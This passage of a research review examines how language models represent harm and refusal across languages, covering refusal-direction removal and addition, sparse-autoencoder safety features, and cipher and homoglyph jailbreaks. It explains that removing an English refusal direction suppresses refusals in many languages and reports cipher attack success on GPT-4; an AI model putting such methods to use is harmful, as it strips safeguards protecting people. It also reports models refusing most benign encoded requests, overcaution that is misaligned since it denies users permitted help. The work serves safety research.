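normalized effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The result is the share of the original refusals that removal eliminated. It is 1 if they all disappear, 0 if nothing changes and negative if the model refuses more. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99:

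(0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76 = 0.99

Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in Bashkir at 0.72. That could pass for a successful attack, but the rate had been 0.88:

(0.72 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = −0.16 / 0.12 = −1.33

Ivanova gives −1.30, from unrounded rates. The table shows compliance after removal for every pair, with the normalized effect in brackets.

| Direction taken from | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
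|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English row supports Wang and colleagues. Qwen seldom refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, but most of its refusals there depend on the English direction. The Bashkir and Tajik rows show that a language in which the model seldom refuses is a poor source for a refusal direction. This makes sense, because the difference between harmful and harmless prompts can only capture refusal if the model refuses some of them. But this reasoning does not explain why removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more in Bashkir.

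Removing the direction from Tajik raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, far more than sampling error could produce. Ivanova's conclusion that the directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction seems to contain part of the refusal signal, though much less than the English one.

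The normalized effect is also easy to misread when few refusals remain. The 0.13 for Belarusian on Bashkir reflects a rise in compliance of only 1.6 percentage points, and the confidence interval for compliance after removal (86.9 to 92.1%) includes the starting rate. With a baseline of 88%, the effect can't exceed 1 but could fall to about −7, so negative values make drops in compliance look larger than they are.

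Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 0.01 in Belarusian, 0.41 in Bashkir and 0.43 in Tajik. Ivanova calls the last two effects partial, but compliance in both languages, where the model had almost never refused, still fell by more than half, much as it did for Yoruba in Gemma. Adding the direction more strongly might have lowered compliance further, given what Aziz and colleagues found. But English directions do not help in every language. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) used one to raise refusal in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, but the same method mostly lowered refusal in Arabic.

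The refusal directions aligned less consistently across languages than in Wang and colleagues' models. Ivanova compared them at layer 30 of 48 (63% depth), where the Belarusian direction was close to the English one but the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it (cosine −0.01). The Bashkir direction came closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40 (73 to 83%), and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25 (42 to 52%). Ivanova suggests that refusal signals in these languages sit at different depths, but the evidence so far is a similarity measure in one model.

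### Comparing directions without removing them

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that models should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote a second version of each to fit local culture and usage.

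Instead of removing directions, Oppong and colleagues compared average activations at the final input token of layer 16, which is at 50% depth in Llama and Mistral and 57% in Qwen. They computed the difference-in-means between harmful and safe prompts in each language, and then how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language:

retained component = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

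A low retained component can mean that r_other is short or that it points in a different direction from r_English. Suppose r_English is (3, 4), so the denominator is 25. If r_other is (0.6, 0.8), which is parallel to r_English but a fifth as long, the numerator is 5 and the retained component is 20%. If r_other is (4, −3), which is as long as r_English but perpendicular to it, the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0 and the retained component is 0%. The table gives the results for literal translations.

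| Retained component | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. The Swahili vector is about 59% as long as the English one and points only partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.46. In the other eleven cases, the cosine lies between −0.15 and 0.14, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular to the English ones. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama.

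The choice of safe prompts may account for much of this. Wang and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the rest from other instruction datasets. Their difference vectors therefore also reflect how those datasets differ in topic, length and format, which could push the vectors apart even if the model represented harm identically in every language.

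Native speakers who read the models' replies also found that the models often understood the prompts poorly. Qwen sometimes mistook Twi prompts for Wolof and answered in French, and some of Mistral's Amharic replies did not contain real words. Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, the one case with a sizeable retained component. This pattern is consistent with a model detecting harm in the languages it can read, but the evidence is weak because it rests on one exception.

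Oppong and colleagues argue that the models often understand a harmful request without connecting it to refusal. Their example is a Swahili reply from Mistral, which they describe as coherent compliance, but the annotation beside it records only limited understanding. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

### Whether the findings conflict

| | Wang and colleagues | Ivanova | Oppong and colleagues |
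|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Yoruba | Belarusian, Bashkir, Tajik | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili |
| Models | Four families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Choice of layer | By effect on refusal | By effect on refusal | Layer 16 throughout |
| Check on translations | Automatic comparison of back-translations | Reading by people who knew related languages | Correction by native speakers |
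| Removed or added directions | Yes | Yes | No |

Oppong and colleagues present their result as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, but it does not contradict the finding about removal. In Ivanova's results, the Bashkir and English directions were at right angles, yet removing the English one eliminated 81% of the refusals in Bashkir. Refusal can therefore depend on the English direction even when the retained component is near zero. Oppong and colleagues would have had to remove the English direction in Twi or Hausa to find out whether refusal in those languages depends on it.

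The figures from Oppong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those from Aziz and colleagues. Both groups tested Amharic and Swahili on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen they used neighbouring layers. Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless prompts along a direction taken from high-resource languages, which normally requires harmful prompts to score higher on average. Oppong and colleagues found a negative retained component in three of the four combinations of language and model. The pooled direction may explain some of the disagreement, but the mismatched safe prompts are the more likely cause.

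Aziz and colleagues' test may instead overstate how well models detect harm, because the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions, and a direction that responds to crime as a topic could separate them from the harmful ones. *Minionese* uses closely matched pairs, which make a harder test. Along its main refusal direction, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was close to zero for Swahili and the lowest-resource languages in all three models. How well a model detects harm in Swahili thus seems to depend heavily on which harmless prompts the harmful ones are compared with.

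The model's training probably matters too. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Ramakrishna P., 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, and found that its harm directions for English and Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 at layer 11.

Poor translation may also have affected the results for the languages with the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues' back-translations scored 72 out of 100 for similarity in Yoruba, against 82 to 91 in the other languages they list. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian and was least sure of Bashkir. Translation is less of a concern for Belarusian, where Ivanova also measured harmful answers. Removing the English direction raised the share of harmful answers in Belarusian from 16% to 91%.

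### What "universal" can still mean

The best-supported finding is that, within one model, removing a refusal direction learned in English eliminated most refusals in every language that Wang and colleagues or Ivanova tested, including those where refusals were rare. But directions learned in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik transferred poorly. The finding also does not imply that harmful prompts activate the direction equally strongly in every language.

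It also seems to apply to only one direction. *Minionese* fitted five refusal directions in each model, starting from the English one, and only the first separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages. The fitting procedure rewarded all five for working outside English, so the failure of the other four is stronger evidence than the success of the first.

A refusal direction may not carry over between models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Within the same model, the best directions from English and Chinese came from nearby layers and tokens. But a direction taken from one of these models had no measurable effect on refusal in Llama-3-8B.

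A refusal direction shared across languages helps an attacker more than a defender. Someone with access to a model's weights can find the direction using only English prompts, and removing it suppresses refusal no matter how weakly a Tajik prompt activates it. A defender who adds the direction must add enough to make up for weak activation in each language. The defender must also avoid adding it to harmless requests, which requires a harm detector that works in that language.

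## Harm detected in the middle, refusal written late

A harm detector inside a model needs a signal of harm that is separate from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models have one. They first observed that models refused the same harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that normally follow a request. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the request.

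Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. Because harm and refusal coincide whenever a model behaves correctly, they also collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each layer, they measured whether the activations for these mistakes were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones.

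Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay near other harmful instructions at the last instruction token, but near other accepted instructions at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have misjudged these instructions, in which case the template token could also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly.

For their causal test, Zhao and colleagues used difference-in-means at the last instruction token to get a harm direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that detects harm should give the agreeable answer, "Certainly".

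| Instruction | Answer without steering | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Only the harmful row is informative for the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" to the harmless instruction. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful instruction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which here means that the instruction is safe. A stronger sense of harm would have pushed the answer toward "Certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to make refusal words more likely, whatever they mean in context.

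A reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words, and that they would expect a mixture of the two behaviours if the model could answer freely.

Punctuation can also affect a harm direction read at a single token. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that the harmful prompts in AdvBench end with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common source of harmless prompts, usually do not. A classifier using only punctuation could separate them almost perfectly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended an instruction explained its score along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Punctuation could therefore produce some of the grouping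 at the last instruction token. It explains the steering result poorly, because a direction for full stops should not make a model label a cake recipe harmful.

Models that can no longer refuse also provide evidence that the harm signal is separate from refusal. Llorente-Saguer tested models whose weights others had edited to delete the refusal direction, using prompts with the final punctuation removed. Harmful and harmless prompts were as easy to separate in these models as in the ordinary versions, and AUC differed by at most 0.003. Most of the models had about a billion parameters or fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal barely changed when they trained models to accept harmful instructions. A classifier built on this signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

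However, the harm signal may not be a single direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. Averaging over many kinds of harm can hide those differences.

### Sarvam-30B layer by layer

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by token position. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, by Ramakrishna P. Kompella and Aadit Mahajan, also separates them by depth and follows both across languages. They mainly study Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first are mixture-of-experts layers, which each contain 128 small subnetworks called experts and send each token through only a few of them.

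The test set had 100 malicious prompts, each paired with a similar but harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Kompella and Mahajan trained a probe at each layer to name the language of a prompt. Guessing among the six languages would be right 17% of the time. The probe was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 (58% depth) and 96% at layer 18, the last. They conclude that the middle of the network strips away the language, but 40% is still more than twice the rate for guessing, so some information about the language remains there.

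At layer 11, the harm axes for the different languages pointed in nearly the same direction. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The English axis was longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, which means that harmful and harmless prompts lay further apart in English. Probes for harm were also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

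A cosine of 0.90 is an angle of about 26 degrees, well below the 40 degrees or more in *Minionese*, where the angles also changed little with depth. Sarvam's training in Indian languages probably explains some of the difference. The methods also differ. *Minionese* took its directions from the weights of trained probes, which can vary more than differences in means, and read them at the last template token. Since Oppong and colleagues found little alignment with English in Twi and Hausa, a shared harm axis may depend on how well a model has learned each language.

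Kompella and Mahajan computed Sarvam's refusal direction as the average difference in activations between generations that refused and generations that complied, read where the model gives its verdict. The absolute cosine between this direction and the harm axis did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. The difference was also concentrated late in the network, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth probably reflects larger activations in general, because layer 18's activations are unusually large overall.

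The near-right angle is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and these two come from different tokens. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction read at the last template token was 73 degrees away from the one read across the words of the request at the same layer. Sarvam's refusals and compliances also differed along the harm axis, by up to 0.95 standard deviations at layer 9. Kompella and Mahajan call this a weak signal, but it is a large effect by the usual conventions.

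To test whether the model uses the same experts for harmful prompts in different languages, the researchers listed, for each language, the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most with harmful prompts. They compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If English and Hindi share six of their ten experts, the overlap is 6 / 14 = 0.43. The average overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11 and 0.03, no better than chance, at layer 18.

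Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the model detects harm with shared experts and writes refusals with different experts for each language, which could explain why refusal fails in some languages and not others. But ranking the experts in any layer produces a top ten, even if none of them has much to do with harm. A chance-level overlap between languages at layer 18 could mean that each language has its own harm experts, or that the lists are mostly noise.

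### Steering once and steering at every step

If the late layers simply acted on the harm signal from the middle layers, strengthening that signal should lead directly to refusal. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm axis at layer 10 during a single forward pass, which produces one token. They then used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal token through the later layers.

| Layer | Without steering | With steering at layer 10 | Change |
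|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

These are natural logarithms, so a rise of 1.70 makes the token e^1.70 ≈ 5.5 times as likely. Most of that gain remained two layers later, but by the output the token was less likely than without steering. Later layers can cancel or outweigh the effect of steering at layer 10. Adding the axis at several layers extended the effect by only one or two layers.

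The single-pass test is also limited because a refusal word was never a realistic next token. A log-probability of −38 is a chance of less than one in ten quadrillion. Sarvam normally begins with reasoning, and a stronger harm signal might change that reasoning without making the model refuse at once.

Steering at every step can change the model's reasoning gradually, because each new token depends on those already written. A small push towards describing a request as dangerous can therefore affect all the text that follows. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm axis at layer 10 for every new token, Sarvam refused 65% of the malicious prompts in Indian languages that it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50 to 78%). It also refused 4% of the benign prompts (1 to 13%). Adding a random direction of the same length restored only about 13% of the missed refusals, so the effect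 did not come merely from disturbing the model.

Sarvam reasons mostly in English letters, even when it answers in an Indian language. The logit lens showed English words such as "harmful" and "unfortunately" by layer 9. The harm axis may therefore work partly by steering English reasoning. If so, models that answer without reasoning first could respond differently.

The effect also depended on where they added the axis:

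| Layer | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 26% | 42% | 53% | 63% | 74% |
| Missed refusals restored | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

Steering worked best at layer 8, while the language was hardest to identify at layer 11, so the layer where languages look most alike is not necessarily the best place to intervene. One likely reason is that more layers can act on a change made at layer 8. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12.

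The comparison between layers is not entirely fair, though. The added vector had the same length at every layer, and activations tend to grow with depth, so it was probably larger relative to the early activations. The sweep also counted only restored refusals, so layer 8 could have made the model refuse more benign prompts too. Layer 10 restored 80% in the sweep but 65% in the main test, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

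Kompella and Mahajan find that Sarvam detects harm in Indian languages, but more weakly than in English, and that adding more of the same signal restores most refusals. They conclude that the model's weaker refusal in these languages is not a failure to detect harm. Their findings fit Aziz and colleagues' explanation just as well, which is that the signal is present but falls short of the refusal threshold.

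### Components that push for and against refusal

Kompella and Mahajan also estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the score of a refusal token. The strongest contributions came from layer 18, where the experts raised the score by 9.5 and attention, which moves information between tokens, lowered it by 8.9. They then changed the strength of these components and measured the effect on perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

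| Change at layer 18 | Missed refusals restored | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut the attention output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the output of the experts | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the expert that all tokens share | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit or remove a few attention heads | 0 to 3% | 0.94 to 1.01 |

Of the changes that worked, halving the attention output had the fewest side effects, and the model refused only 1 of 35 benign prompts. Cutting the output further restored fewer refusals and damaged the model more, so the size of the cut needs careful tuning. The 50% rate for doubling the experts comes from six prompts, and the outputs were degraded text instead of clean refusals. Editing individual attention heads (the units that make up attention) did no better than leaving the model alone, although many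 of those replies reached the length limit before a verdict. The rates also come from different sets of prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

Some of these results recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It complied with an average of 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Experts at layer 47, next to the output, moved the model toward refusal, and attention at layer 40 moved it away with equal strength. The harm-related experts for English and the Indian languages again overlapped most in the middle layers and hardly at all near the output.

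The components were much less useful for changing Qwen's behaviour. Strengthening the experts raised refusal by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and stronger changes broke the model's output. The Qwen version tested does not write out its reasoning, so the experiment could not show whether refusal builds up over many steps, as it seems to in Sarvam.

### Safety features tied to a language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for safety signals in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and found them mostly in the late layers. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

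activation ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction called a feature, and each s is how active that feature is. Most of the s values are zero. An activation from a Hindi question about fraud might be mostly the sum of two features, one active on Hindi text and one active on fraud. The autoencoder does not label its features, so researchers must infer what each one represents from the inputs that activate it.

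For Llama, the dictionary at each layer had 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active at a time. The reconstructions captured 78% of the variation in Llama's activations and 87% in Qwen's. This method would miss a safety signal in the remainder.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar gave the models 7,745 risky questions about technology in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each response was harmful. For every layer and language, the researchers then scored the features that were active at the last token of the prompt:

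score = (mutual information between feature and label) × (sign of the average difference)

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activity reveals about whether the response will be harmful. The sign is positive if the feature is more active before harmful responses and negative if more active before harmless ones. The top five of each type were kept and named harm features and harmless features.

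| Model | Layers | Harm features peak | Harmless features peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | layers 19–31 (59–97%) | layers 14–31 (44–97%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | layers 21–26 (75–93%) | layers 21–27 (75–96%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | layers 28–40 (67–95%) | layers 33–38 (79–90%) |

The ranges cover all eight languages. The earliest peak was for harmless features in Vietnamese in Llama, but most peaks were well past the middle of the model. Harm features usually peaked before harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma harmless features peaked first in five of the eight languages.

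The researchers picked out features for each language in a similar way. To compare their directions with those of the safety features, they took each safety feature's cosine similarity with the closest language feature and averaged the results. In the late layers, the average for harm features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. In Gemma it was between 0.08 and 0.13. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this overlap entanglement, because changing a safety feature may also change the language of the output.

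They tested this by changing features while the models wrote the first 100 tokens of a response. In one experiment, they removed the harm features for Hindi. In another, they removed the harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced its harm features with those for Chinese. "Similarity" below compares harm features with language features for the Hindi experiment, and Vietnamese safety features with Chinese safety features for the swap.

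| Experiment | Model | Similarity | Harmful responses before | After | Fully fluent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi removal | Llama | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76% |
| Hindi removal | Qwen | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79% |
| Hindi removal | Gemma | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95% |
| Vietnamese–Chinese swap | Llama | 0.03 | 26.5% | 20.1% | 98% |
| Vietnamese–Chinese swap | Qwen | 0.81 | 19.6% | 15.6% | 64% |
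| Vietnamese–Chinese swap | Gemma | 0.22 | 9.7% | 7.9% | 90% |

Removing the Hindi features made Llama and Qwen write much less in Hindi, while Gemma mostly kept writing in Hindi. After the swap, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. In one example, Qwen refused a Vietnamese request in Chinese. When the researchers instead chose safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features, Qwen kept writing in Vietnamese, but harmful responses fell only from 19.6% to 17.2%.

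These results support the link between entanglement and changes of language, but they are weaker evidence about safety. The judges were told to count incoherent responses as safe, and over a fifth of the responses from Llama and Qwen were no longer fully fluent, so some of the fall in harmful responses to Hindi prompts could come from damaged text. It is also unclear why the swap made all three models safer, since it removed features associated with harmless responses and replaced one set of harm features with another.

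Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compared safety features between languages. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most features in the middle layers, before the safety signals peaked. In Qwen, they shared the most in the late layers, especially Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. English shared the least with other languages in all three models. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues could suppress refusal in many languages with a direction from English. The two findings are compatible if different features in each language add up to a similar overall direction, or if five features per language are too few to show what the languages share.

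A feature may change its meaning between languages. In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, one feature was more active before refusals in English but less active before refusals in Japanese. The evidence is thin. The experiment used 200 prompts and a dictionary of about 16,000 features, so many features would correlate with refusal in English by chance but not in other languages. It also cut replies off after 30 tokens, so a Japanese refusal that opened with a long polite phrase could have counted as an answer.

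### Labels on prompts and labels on responses

Kompella and Mahajan found a harm signal in the middle of the network that languages share. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found late safety signals that, in two of three models, overlap with language signals. The results probably differ largely because the two pairs labelled different things as harmful. Kompella and Mahajan derived the Sarvam harm axis by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, regardless of how the model responded. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used sparse autoencoders to compare harmful responses with harmless ones, and nearly all their prompts were risky.

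Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 dangerous questions and refuses the other 70. A feature that detects danger perfectly is active on all 100, so it can't be used to predict which ones the model will answer. A feature that prepares the model to begin with an apology is active only on the 70 it refuses, so it predicts the outcome perfectly. Scoring features by how well they predict the response would discard the danger detector and keep the apology feature.

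This would explain the late peaks and the overlap with language, because a model must prepare its first words in a particular language. Qian and Scherrer's models also settled on the output language late, at roughly the depths where many of the safety features peak. Upadhyaya and Sikdar may therefore have measured, at least partly, how the model was about to write its answer.

The Sarvam results support this explanation because both patterns appear in one model. Labels on prompts gave a shared signal in the middle layers, and labels on responses gave a difference that was largest near the output. However, Kompella and Mahajan also read the two signals at different tokens, and Zhao and colleagues showed that the choice of token matters.

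| Signal | What the researchers compared | Where they read it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction, Zhao and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts | Last token of the instruction |
| Harm axis, Kompella and Mahajan | Harmful and harmless prompts | The prompt |
| Refusal direction, Kompella and Mahajan | Refusals and compliance | The model's verdict |
| Safety features, Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Harmful and harmless responses | Last token of the prompt |

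Labels cannot account for everything, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar used the same kind of labels for all three models, yet Gemma's safety features hardly overlapped with language in the late layers. That may be due to how Google trained Gemma, or to its autoencoders, which came from a different source and were trained on the version without chat training. The Qwen experiment with perpendicular features also slightly lowered the rate of harmful responses without changing the language, so the signals that predict a response are not entirely about wording.

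A better comparison would apply both kinds of label to the same prompts, model and tokens. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did part of this with English prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. It first kept the labels on prompts and changed only the token, taking a harm direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the template. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 (38% depth) and diverged most between layers 20 and 28 (63 to 88%). So Llama does not separate harm and refusal at every layer, whereas Sarvam seems to. Some of the similarity at layer 12 could come from the prompts, since the harmful and harmless ones came from datasets that differ in more than harm.

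Chua and colleagues then computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the responses. They compared harmful responses with benign ones to get a harm direction, and refusals with harmful responses to get a refusal direction. At layer 27 (84% depth), each direction lined up with the corresponding one from the prompt, while the harm and refusal directions were almost perpendicular to each other. The model therefore seems to use related signals to represent harm in a request and harm in its own answer, even late in the network.

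They also examined successful jailbreaks that reworded a request until the model answered it. The harm signal was negative while the model read these prompts, but became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer. That later signal may partly reflect the topic of the text, because the comparison was with responses to ordinary requests. Even so, a monitor that reads activations only at the end of the prompt would miss these cases, while one that keeps reading during the response could catch them.

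## Ciphers and encoded text

A model has usually seen some Swahili or Zulu during training, but it may have seen almost no text in a particular cipher. It then has to decode the request by applying a rule, which small models often cannot do. Encoding is therefore a harsher test than translation of whether harm detection survives a change of surface form. The results are also harder to interpret, because a model may fail to refuse a harmful request only because it could not decode it.

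In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) used several ciphers and character encodings to send GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 harmful requests in English and Chinese, covering 11 kinds of harm. Each request was part of a longer prompt that set up a conversation in cipher and included examples of unsafe answers. With the most effective English encoding, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 72.1% of requests on average and GPT-3.5 to 23.7%. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was safer partly because it could not follow the conversation. In a sample of replies in one simple letter cipher, 94% of GPT-4's made sense and none of GPT-3.5's did. Wei and colleagues had found the same pattern with Base64.

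In one condition, Yuan and colleagues kept the surrounding prompt about ciphers but wrote the request, examples and answers in ordinary language. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of English requests about crime, compared with 55.3 to 73.4% in the real ciphers. With the unsafe examples but no mention of ciphers, the rate was only 1.0%. They suggest that the prompt evokes a "secret cipher" inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the prompt caused most of the unsafe answers and the encoding added little.

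### Refusals that no longer track harm

Yuan and colleagues sent only harmful requests, as most tests of encoded attacks do. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm in encoded text from one that rejects everything encoded. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes, in plain text and encoded.

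The main encoding replaces Latin letters with homoglyphs, look-alike letters from another alphabet. A person would hardly notice the change, but the model receives different tokens and about four times as many of them. All four models could still read the encoded text, and in a separate test they recovered the original text of 88 to 98% of the harmful requests.

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched benign requests in the same form. For Llama-3.1-8B it disappears completely:

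plain text: 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82

encoded: 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00

Qwen2.5-7B keeps most of its gap:

plain text: 0.92 − 0.11 = 0.81

encoded: 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61

In encoded text, Llama refuses harmless questions as often as dangerous ones. It looks slightly safer than Qwen when only harmful requests are counted (0.99 against 0.91).

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, encoded | Benign, plain | Benign, encoded | Gap, plain | Gap, encoded |
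|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In plain text, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests differ by up to 0.57. Encoding shrinks that range to 0.08, barely more than the 0.04 that four identical models would typically show in a test of this size. The range on benign requests grows from 0.15 to 0.69. Mistral shows why this matters. It refuses only 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in encoded text, which a conventional benchmark would record as a large gain in safety, but its refusals of benign requests rise from 1% to 63%. (Mistral's harm gap may not have changed at all, since the confidence interval for its loss includes zero. The losses in the other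 three models are clear.)

In these figures, the AI judge also counted replies as refusals if they repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. When two other AI models labelled a sample of 200 responses, they classed an estimated 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as repetition or irrelevance. Excluding replies that repeated the encoded text hardly changed the harm gaps for homoglyphs, but that check still included irrelevant replies. Llama's 0.99 on benign requests may therefore partly reflect a failure to engage with them, much like the off-topic replies that Bin Safi found in Arabizi.

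Poor decoding of the benign requests does not explain the result. Three of the models decoded benign and harmful requests at rates within two percentage points of each other. Tülu decoded 78% of the benign requests and 88% of the harmful ones, but this difference is too small to account for its smaller gap.

### The template without the encoding

An encoded request normally comes in a template stating that the text is encoded. To separate the effect of this statement from that of the encoding itself, Zhang and colleagues put the original, readable requests in the same template. The drop in the harm gap from plain text to this condition measures the effect of the statement, and the further drop with fully encoded requests measures what the changed characters add.

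For Llama, the gap was 0.83 in plain text, 0.16 when the template described the text as encoded but left it unchanged, and −0.01 when the text was actually encoded. (These numbers come from a separate run and differ slightly from those above.) The template alone reduced the gap by 0.67, about four-fifths of the total loss, and encoding the characters reduced it by another 0.17. Llama's refusals of benign requests rose from 10% to 83% just because the prompt described them as encoded.

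| Model | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, encoded | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

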